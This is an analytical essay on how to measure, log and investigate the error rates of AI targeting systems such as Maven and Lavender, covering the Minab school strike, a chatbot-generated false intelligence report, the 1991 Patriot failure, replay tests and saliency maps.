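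Someone would first have to measure the human analysts' error rate. If analysts get 20 minutes and a second source for each image while the machine gets only the image, the conditions aren't equivalent. If analysts get 14 seconds, as Sankar's claim about Maven implies, their error rate may be so high that almost any machine passes. The bill lets the department choose the analysts' test conditions, and that could determine whether the machine passes.

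Adding misses and false alarms together can also mislead. Suppose human operators miss 10 percent of targets and wrongly mark 1 percent of other objects, while the machine has a rate of 2 percent for both. On a test set of 500 targets and 500 non-targets, the people make 55 errors and the machine makes 20, so the machine passes. But among 10,000 objects with 100 real targets, the people make 109 errors and the machine makes 200. The machine would wrongly mark 198 civilian objects, twice as many as the people it replaced. A better test would compare misses and false alarms separately.

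"Commander intent" is an awkward standard for protecting civilians. If a commander orders a strike on a building because an outdated database still lists it as a barracks, a weapon that hits the building has arguably done what he intended. But one could also say he intended to hit a barracks, which would make the same strike an error. Testers would need to choose between these interpretations before scoring any results.

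The words "does not exceed" also raise a statistical problem. If the machine and the operators have the same error rate, no number of cases will reliably prove that the machine's isn't higher, because chance will make it look slightly worse about half the time. Drug regulators handle this by allowing a margin. With a margin of one percentage point and true error rates of 5 percent, testers would need about 5,900 cases each for the machine and the operators. That is feasible for still images but would be a large undertaking for full field exercises.

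### The accuracy figures that exist

Few measurements of Maven's accuracy are public. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30 percent in snow. These figures are second-hand, as Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson had published them in a 2024 article that drew on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven.

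With a gap of 24 points, a test with 100 tanks is enough to show clearly that analysts did better. The main limitation is that the figures appear to be detection rates, and without a false-alarm rate they can't show how many ordinary trucks the system called tanks. The figures are also old, and the Pentagon has since replaced or retrained much of the software. They are evidence that Maven was once worse than people at one task, but only weak evidence about its performance in Iran.

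*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports newer figures from the book. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines. No comparable figure for the Iran campaign is public. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said the government won't tell the public whether the main AI systems in the war work at all.

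A detector's score may have little to do with harm, as one strike shows. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

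In a test of vehicle detection, this would count as a success for the machine and a miss for the people, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error was treating the vehicle as hostile, which the detector's accuracy on vehicles doesn't measure. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly describes the public record, but it doesn't establish that Maven made things worse. Civilian deaths can rise after a new system arrives because the military bombs more, or bombs more crowded places.

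The best-known error rate for any targeting system comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources said that officers knew it made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) also cites the Guardian's report that the program identified 37,000 potential targets.

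+972 reported that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged about 90 percent of them to be linked to Hamas. That is a precision of about 90 percent. Many retellings call the remainder a 10 percent error rate without saying that it is a share of the people marked. The false-alarm rate is a different figure, the share of all civilians whom Lavender wrongly marked. The check also couldn't show how many militants Lavender missed.

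If the 10 percent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. With a sample of 300, sampling error would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The true number could be higher, because the checkers relied on Israeli intelligence files and would have counted anyone the files wrongly described as a militant as correctly identified. The figure also leaves out everyone else in the building, so a strike that killed the right man and his neighbors would still count as accurate.

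Israel's military said the data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that fully checking the claims would require access to the military's systems. The 10 percent figure is therefore anonymous testimony about an internal check, which is weaker evidence than a published test.

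### New places and repeated errors

The fall from 70 to 30 percent in the Philippines is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Training adjusts a detector's weights to fit whatever patterns separate the labels in the training images. In Afghanistan, people stood out against dusty yellow ground, so a detector could do well partly by relying on that contrast. In the Philippines, the background was thick green jungle. *Point, click, destroy* also mentions trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

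Repairing such a failure takes new data. According to the review, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose, with decoys or camouflage. The Pentagon can cause one too, as it did in 2026 when it replaced the language models in Maven. Claude's error rate can't reliably predict Grok's, even if the analyst's screen looks the same.

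A detector's precision can fall when targets are rarer, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The detector in the first example has a precision of 15 percent in an area where 1 percent of objects are targets, but under 2 percent where only 0.1 percent are.

An average error rate makes repeated errors harder to see. A detector might misidentify 5 percent of civilian buildings in testing, with those errors covering every building of one type, such as low schools with a wall around them. The testers' report and the average would look the same if the errors were scattered at random. But in a city where that type makes up 20 percent of civilian buildings, the detector will misidentify 20 percent of all civilian buildings there every time it runs. Copies of one model given the same image and settings will produce essentially the same score, whereas human analysts usually differ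 somewhat in what they notice, though they too can share a mistaken belief.

The same error rate can do more damage when a system processes targets faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. If one target in ten were wrong, that would mean 100 errors a day at the old capacity and 500 at the new one. These figures reflect processing capacity, and the military struck far fewer targets.

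Checking against a different kind of source can break the pattern. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the bill's first five years. If the detector wrongly marked 5 percent of civilian buildings as targets and the second source wrongly confirmed one in ten of those, together they would fail on 0.5 percent. The error rate falls that far only if the second source has different weaknesses. A person who consults the same outdated map that misled the software would confirm every mistake the map caused. The senators' September letter cited public reports that targeting platforms had repeatedly produced false outputs by relying on outdated data or inventing information, though Gulf News notes that nobody has independently established these failures.

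### Strikes that nobody checks

All of these calculations need a known right answer, which engineers call ground truth. In a test, the testers supply it. After a real strike, someone has to find out what was in the building and who died, and the Pentagon has been dismantling the organization set up to do that.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated a 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. By the end of September 2025, the department hadn't fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives. The Army had been building a data platform to record incidents of civilian harm in a standard form, but stopped paying for it even though it was on schedule to begin use on October 1, 2025. The inspector general found that the center responsible for civilian protection therefore lacked a tool meant to serve three of the nine purposes the law assigns it.

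One of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce target misidentification and the cognitive biases that contribute to it. The inspector general rated it partially complete in February 2025 and later downgraded it to "at risk." The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which challenge a staff's assumptions before a strike, but the loss of contract money threatened the school. The plan also told the Joint Staff to standardize the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, and the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met the plan's intent. If "probable" means 60 percent to one unit and 80 percent to another, nobody can compare an analyst's judgment with a detector's score.

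The Joint Staff contested several of the inspector general's conclusions, and the under secretary for policy said the center complied with the law because it still had a full-time staff. Current and former personnel told ProPublica that the civilian-protection mission had shrunk by about 90 percent by the time of the Minab strike. They also said it was impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. The inspector general was not evaluating AI, and the cuts would matter just as much if people had picked every target without AI.

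A strike on the wrong target doesn't enter the statistics as an error if nobody investigates it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top US commander for the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, but investigators examine only 100 strikes and find five mistakes. An official could report five confirmed errors in 1,000 strikes, or 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

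A random sample would solve this with less work than investigating every strike. If the investigators chose their 100 strikes at random and found five mistakes, they would have an unbiased estimate of 5 percent, with a likely range of roughly 2 to 11 percent. Congress could require such a sample by law. Strikes identified through complaints aren't a random sample, because complaints depend on who survived and whether they can reach an American official.

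Investigators would also need to know which strikes involved AI. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the department, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it couldn't determine whether it had used AI. If that is still true, the department can't calculate an error rate for AI-proposed targets in combat, even if its investigators visit every strike site.

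### The person and the machine together

The military doesn't fire at everything a detector marks, so the error rate that matters most for civilians is the combined rate of the software and the people who review its output. The detector in the earlier example produced 90 correct detections and 495 false alarms. If reviewers keep all the correct detections and reject 90 percent of the false alarms, about 50 false alarms remain and precision rises from 15 to 64 percent. If reviewers of the same software's output reject only 20 percent of the false alarms, 396 remain and precision is 19 percent.

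The second case is plausible because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

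People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Responses also changed when the task was harder and when the adviser was described as more or less competent.

The experiment can't supply an error rate for trained targeting staff, because its participants were ordinary adults answering a survey with no lives at stake. Its results are still a reason to worry about brief training courses, which may take people from knowing little and being wary to knowing just enough to trust the machine too much. The results also suggest that publishing an accuracy figure could affect accuracy, because an analyst who has heard that the detector is 95 percent accurate may look less carefully at the next yellow box.

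How many errors human review catches also depends on how much time reviewers have and what they look for. One of Abraham's sources said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure that the target was male. This check would catch a woman on the list but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, which is one of the errors that the sources said Lavender made. Treating the software and the reviewer as independent safeguards would understate the combined error rate, because they would miss the same cases.

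Testers can measure the combined rate directly by planting known false marks among real ones during an exercise and counting how many the staff approve. Airport security agencies similarly insert fictitious images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. The results would be valid only for the workload in the exercise, because staff who catch most of the planted errors at 50 targets a day may catch few at 400.

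### Whether reliability is enough without an explanation

If the Pentagon did all of this well and could show Congress a low combined error rate, would Congress still need to know why the system marked a particular building?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that demanding an explainable system at the expense of a more accurate one can harm the patients the demand is supposed to protect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. They were justified because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. Explanations can also be persuasive but wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden death, until a trial found that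 patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who didn't.

The argument also applies fairly strongly to targeting. If an opaque detector wrongly marks 1 percent of 9,900 civilian buildings and an explainable one wrongly marks 3 percent, the explainable one wrongly marks 198 more buildings. It would be hard to justify those errors to the people living there by saying that the detector's reasons could be inspected.

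The usual objection to relying on error rates is that a rate describes a class of cases, while a commander has to justify a strike on one building. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated why statistics alone seem inadequate for such a judgment. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid, any one spectator probably sneaked in, yet it seems wrong for a court to make him pay on that basis alone, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

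This reply overlooks a difference if it treats a detector's mark as the same kind of evidence, because the detector responded to an image of this particular building, as a human witness would have. Courts rely on witnesses without examining their brains, and a witness's reliability is also a fact about a class of cases. But the reply is right that every case belongs to many classes, and that the error rate may differ greatly between them.

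A system might mark 1,000 buildings, 900 because of their appearance and 100 because military trucks stood next door. If 2 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second are marked wrongly, the system has made 78 errors, an overall error rate of 7.8 percent. But once the reason for a building's mark is known, the chance that the mark is wrong is either 2 percent or 60 percent, and a commander would want to know which before approving the strike. Here an explanation makes the estimate of error more accurate, which is a stronger reason for wanting one than a general right to be told why.

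A defender of London can answer that testers could find this out without looking inside the model, by sorting the test cases by whether trucks are nearby and reporting a separate error rate for each group. This is a good reason for Congress to ask for rates by terrain, building type and surroundings rather than one average. But the method works only for groups that somebody thought of in advance and that contain enough test cases. Nobody would have a separate rate for walled schools unless someone had already suspected a problem with them.

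*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a medical case in which ordinary accuracy tests failed to expose a pattern that models had learned. Models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital data because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed care. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but researchers chose not to use it on patients. They had seen the asthma rule in a simpler model that they could read, and they couldn't be sure what else the network had learned.

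London's argument depends on testing a system on the specific task and population for which people will use it. Medical researchers can often do this by following patients to see who recovers. The Pentagon could do the same for Maven in combat only by investigating what its strikes hit.

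## Reconstructing a strike from records

An investigation of a single strike starts with whatever records the software and the people involved left. An error rate is of little use here, because even a very accurate system is sometimes wrong and investigators need to know what happened in this case. They can often learn that from good records. Records seldom show why a model gave its output, but investigators can use them to run the model again and test possible reasons.

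### What to keep

To reconstruct how a building ended up on a strike list, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | What it has to include | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The image and map entry exactly as the system received them, with the date of the picture and the date someone last checked the entry | Whether the information was current |
| Model version and settings | The exact weights, the score threshold and, for a language model, the settings that control randomness | Which software made the recommendation |
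| Prompts | The user's question, the standing instructions the platform adds, and any documents it retrieves | What the language model was responding to |
| Scores and raw outputs | Every score, including those below the threshold, and the language model's text before anyone edited it | Whether the mark was a close call |
| Alternatives and warnings | The other candidates on the screen, their order, and any alerts | Whether the reviewer had a reason to hesitate |
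| Review | When each person opened and closed the case, and what they looked at or changed | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Approval | The name and role of everyone who approved a step | Whom to question |

A database may keep only a "last updated" date for each entry. That date changes when a clerk fixes the spelling of a place name, so an entry can appear current even if nobody has looked at the building in ten years. The database should also keep every old version of an entry. After a mistaken strike, a conscientious officer will correct the map straight away, and if the database stores only the latest version, the correction destroys the best evidence of what the system received.

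Investigators also need to know that nobody altered the log afterwards. Engineers can compute a *hash* of each entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone changes even one character of the entry. Each new entry then includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would have to recompute every later hash as well, and would still be caught out if an inspector general held a copy of the latest one. (This protects the log only from later tampering. A false entry stays false.)

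Text records would be easy to store. Maven users process nearly two billion tokens each day on the top-secret network. At four characters per token, that is about 8 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Drone video takes far more space, but an investigator mainly needs the frames that the detector scored.

The rules on what to keep are loose. The National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions, but FedScoop notes that each agency decides when a use has gone beyond personal convenience. A command could decide that an analyst's chatbot session hasn't, and not keep it. Just Security points out that the 2026 Senate bills give little guidance on what information investigators would need.

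Even a perfect log mostly records what happened. Suppose the log for the hypothetical building lists all three possible reasons for the mark (the barracks-like look, a map entry from 2016 and trucks next door) and shows that an analyst confirmed the mark after 11 seconds. A committee could fairly conclude that somebody should have checked the map, but not that the system marked the building because of the map entry.

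### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Congress has at least once received a full explanation of why a weapon system acted as it did, though that system ran an older kind of software. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the area never fired at the Scud. Howard Wolpe, who chaired a House investigations subcommittee, asked GAO to find out why, and GAO published its answer in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

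When the Patriot's radar picked up an object, the software used the object's speed and the time to predict where it would be next. The software then searched only a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. If the object appeared there, the software started tracking it. Otherwise, it treated the first detection as a false alarm.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer stored the number in a 24-bit register and cut off the rest:

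stored value = 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

error per tenth of a second ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels at roughly 1,700 meters per second, so it covers well over half a kilometer in that time. GAO calculated that the range gate had shifted by 687 meters. The software therefore searched an empty part of the sky and dropped the target.

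The rounding error would have done almost no harm if the whole program had used the same slightly slow clock, because tracking depends on the difference between two times, and equal errors cancel. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the program but not others, so the software was subtracting times with different errors.

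The Army already knew about the problem because Israeli crews had sent it data two weeks earlier showing that the range gate drifted after only eight hours. The Army wrote a correction and warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which would have taken about a minute, would have reset the clock.

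American commanders decided against attaching portable data recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown, though the Israelis had used them. In a second report, in 1992, the GAO concluded that there wasn't enough data to say conclusively how well the Patriot had performed in the war.

GAO could explain the Dhahran failure because people had written the program, and each instruction had a purpose that others could state. One instruction was supposed to convert tenths of a second into seconds. Anyone could compare what it did with that purpose, calculate on paper the error after any number of hours, and check the result against the Israeli data.

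This isn't possible with learned weights. Training sets the weights in an image detector, and no specification gives their correct values, so there is nothing to compare them with. A small error in one weight usually doesn't matter. Engineers often round every weight in a model to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which is far coarser than the Patriot's rounding, and the model typically loses only a little accuracy. The detector's behavior comes from millions of weights acting together, and it can wrongly mark a school even when every weight is exactly as training left it.

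But a targeting platform also contains a lot of ordinary code, including the database lookup, the threshold, and any rule that hides or flags old data. Investigators can read that code the same way they could read the Patriot's. The worst known targeting error of the Iran war may have had more to do with that part of the system than with any model.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Many other articles repeat the same reporting and credit it to Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

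NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* gives the history of the school's site, which was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 American analysts noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but nobody updated the main entry.

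NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 ought to have shown the walls and the soccer pitch. The picture may have been older or too coarse, or "did not show the school" may mean only that nothing in it was labeled as a school. A log containing the picture and its capture date would settle the matter.

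The reports about warnings also differ. The 2019 note never reached the people who chose the targets, which suggests they didn't know. But Just Security refers to later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, which would mean somebody did know. Both could be true of different warnings. Whether anyone acted reasonably depends heavily on who knew, and establishing that requires a record of which alerts appeared on whose screen and who dismissed them.

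The role of AI remains unproven. In March, The Washington Post (2026) traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, who would have had little reason to doubt the listing unless they compared old and new images. The later accounts say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch outdated or conflicting intelligence. These accounts overlap, since relying too much on software is a human mistake. Nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned, or that a model rather than a person first proposed the school as a target.

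Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions said they had already found some anomalies.

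If these accounts are right, the software's main alleged failure was that it didn't give a warning. An ordinary log is bad at capturing that because it stores outputs, and here there was no output. Investigators would need a record of which checks the platform was set up to run, which of them ran on this site, and what the staff had been told about them. If Maven had no function for spotting a stale entry in February, the staff were relying on a check that didn't exist, and studying the model's weights wouldn't explain the result.

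Casualty counts differ by source. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 civilians, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175 people. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the total at about 180. CNN attributes a figure of 168 children to Iranian state media, but the state broadcaster's own article, Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), gives 168 *civilians*. Someone probably reported the total as a number of children. It's safe to say that the strike killed more than 150 people and that over 100 of them were children, which is also the figure in AP's July reconstruction (2026).

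The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. The head of Central Command said in May that it was coming to an end, and in July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In late September the department had still released no findings and said the matter was under investigation. By then UN investigators had concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, but proper logs should make much of it quite easy to establish.

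### The ship that the military nearly boarded

The second incident that members of Congress cited in their letters involved a language model, and the evidence against the AI is stronger in this case. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the Iran war. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to two sources cited in *US military AI blunder* (Hindustan Times).

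Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the steps:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
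3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report.
4. The analyst circulated the report, and officials treated it like any other.

The third step probably did as much damage as the second. An experienced reader may well doubt a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked it. A field in the report showing which sentences came from a model, and from which sources, would have kept that reason for doubt visible.

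The senators' letter, as quoted by Gulf News, called this case a "potential" hallucination, though people often drop the qualifier. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, which would be a hallucination, but it may instead have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or repeated an error in one of the intercepts. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not comment. The origin of the report is also unclear. According to the senators' letter, the Pacific branch distributed it, but according to CNN, the branch supplied the underlying information.

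The saved prompt, the documents the chatbot retrieved and its original answer would show which of these possibilities is true. If the nuclear link appears in an intercept, the source was at fault, but if it appears nowhere in the material, the model made it up. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN there is no single standard for checking the systems' output, so it's quite possible that nobody kept all three records.

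### Running the case again

A good log also allows a test called replay. Investigators run the stored case through the same software with one input changed and see whether the output changes, which requires only black-box access.

The hypothetical building has three possible reasons for its mark, each of which investigators can switch on or off, so there are eight versions of the case. The simple model from the first section gives these scores, against a threshold of 0.5:

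| Looks like a barracks | Old map entry | Trucks next door | Score | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.92 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.88 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.73 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.62 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.38 | no |
| yes | no | no | 0.27 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.12 | no |

The first row shows the case as it happened. Removing any one of the three inputs leaves the mark in place, so an official who replayed the case with only the map corrected could truthfully report that the old map made no difference to the result.

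The other rows show why that conclusion is wrong. The old map entry alone was enough to produce the mark. The building's appearance and the trucks were also enough, but only together. Lawyers know this problem from cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The Pentagon wouldn't have saved this building by correcting the map, at least while the trucks were there.

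In this toy case, replay recovers the weights too. Reversing the score formula gives *z* = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so *z* is about 3.5 in the first row and 0.5 with the map entry removed. The difference, 3, is the weight on the map entry. This is harder with real models, because the effect of one input usually depends on the others. For example, trucks may matter a lot beside a long, low building but not at all beside a tower.

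Changing a map entry is simple, but removing a neighboring base from a satellite image is harder because something has to fill the gap. If investigators paint it gray, the image will be unlike any in the detector's training data, and the score may drop because of the gray patch rather than the missing base. To check for this, they can paint a patch of the same size over an empty field and see whether that also lowers the score. A real picture of the same building on a day when the trucks were away would be better, if one exists.

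Replay can also narrow down which features of the trucks raise the score. Investigators could replace the trucks with school buses. If the score stays just as high, the detector is probably responding to large parked vehicles in general, and it may well mark schools. Investigators can learn this without opening the model, but only if someone thinks to try buses.

Two replays would be especially useful for Minab. The first would correct the compound's entry and rebuild the target list. If the school dropped off, its inclusion had depended on the old entry. The second would keep the old entry but add the analysts' 2019 note, to test whether Maven flagged the contradiction, as Central Command staff reportedly assumed it would. Neither replay would show how a person would have reacted to a warning.

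### Where replay fails

To replay a strike, investigators need the software as it was that day. The Pentagon has dropped Anthropic's models from Maven, so they can't use the current platform to replay a February case that involved Claude. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but that wording may not cover versions built only for government customers. Investigators would also need help from Anthropic, which has been in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Even with the right model, they would need the old instructions, document-search tools and database contents, because a language model's answer depends on all of them.

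A second difficulty is that outputs can vary randomly between runs. If the chatbot in the ship case gave its false answer only 1 percent of the time, investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Failing to reproduce the error in ten or twenty runs is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot cannot make it. To test whether an input affects the answer, investigators have to compare rates. If the nuclear claim appears in 30 of 100 runs with the original manifest and in 2 of 100 with one line removed, that line makes the claim more likely.

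Setting the model always to pick the most likely token helps, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The cause was rounding, as at Dhahran. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. A different order changes the rounding slightly, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so changes the rest of the answer. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The Pentagon could require such software for targeting, though it would run more slowly.

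The number of inputs is the hardest of these problems. Each input can be included or left out, so three inputs allow eight combinations, 20 allow more than a million, and Central Command's 179 data sources allow about 8 × 10⁵³. Nobody can run more than a tiny fraction of them. Investigators could remove each source in turn, then each of the 15,931 pairs, which would take under five hours at one second per run. This would find the two-way overlap in the building example, but it would not explain a mark that four sources each supported independently. It also treats a satellite image as one input, when the reason for the mark may be a particular shadow in the image.

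Investigators have to guess which changes are worth trying, and they base their guesses on what people already suspect. After Minab, everybody would think of an old map entry and a neighboring base, but fewer people would have thought of them before.

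## Heat maps and other explanations of image recognition

A heat map, or saliency map, colors the pixels that seem to matter most to a model's output, so it can suggest what to change when investigators replay a case. It covers the whole image, including parts nobody would have thought to check. But the marked pixels may not have caused the output, and some popular kinds of map look almost the same whether or not the model has learned anything.

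### How software makes a heat map

Software can work backward through a detector's calculations and find out how much the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. For a score *S* and a pixel with brightness *xᵢ*, this number is the gradient:

gᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues explain in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that the gradient measures how much a change in each input would change the prediction "in a small neighborhood around the input." A large positive value means that brightening the pixel a little raises the score, and a large negative value means that it lowers the score. To make the map, the software typically drops the minus signs, gives the largest value the hottest color, and lays the colors over the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for such maps. Because the largest value always gets the hottest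 color under this scaling, every map has a hot spot, even if no part of the picture matters much.

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and deleting a truck is a large one. In the toy model of the hypothetical building, the score is 0.97 when all three inputs are present, and the gradient for the old map entry is 3 × 0.97 × 0.03, or just under 0.09. This suggests that deleting the entry would barely matter, but doing so lowers the score by 0.35, to 0.62. The gradient is small because the score is already close to its ceiling of 1, where the curve is nearly flat. A method called Integrated Gradients is meant to correct for this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

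*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a cruder method, covering one part of the image at a time and watching the output. Covering a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture with a 50-by-50-pixel patch, one position after another, takes 400 runs. Because this is a form of replay, it has the same problem with gray patches but needs only black-box access. Calculating a gradient requires the weights, so a committee would probably get its gradient maps from the vendor or the Pentagon.

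### The classifier that recognized horses by a tag

The best-known success of heat maps involves a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models, a deep neural network and an older type of classifier, that both did well on the collection's test images, including those of horses. It used a method that divides a model's score for an image among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the score.

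The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the people who organized and entered competitions with these photographs had missed the tags for many years.

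The researchers then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's horse score dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse." The heat map had suggested a cause, and the editing confirmed it. (The name "Clever Hans" comes from a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still cites the tagged photographs as a case where high accuracy gave no indication of the mechanism.)

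A military system could have the same flaw. Drone video often has text and crosshairs on the screen, and if most of the training clips of enemy vehicles came from one type of drone, a detector could learn the layout of that drone's display instead of the vehicles. Its error rate would look fine until the Pentagon used it with another type of drone.

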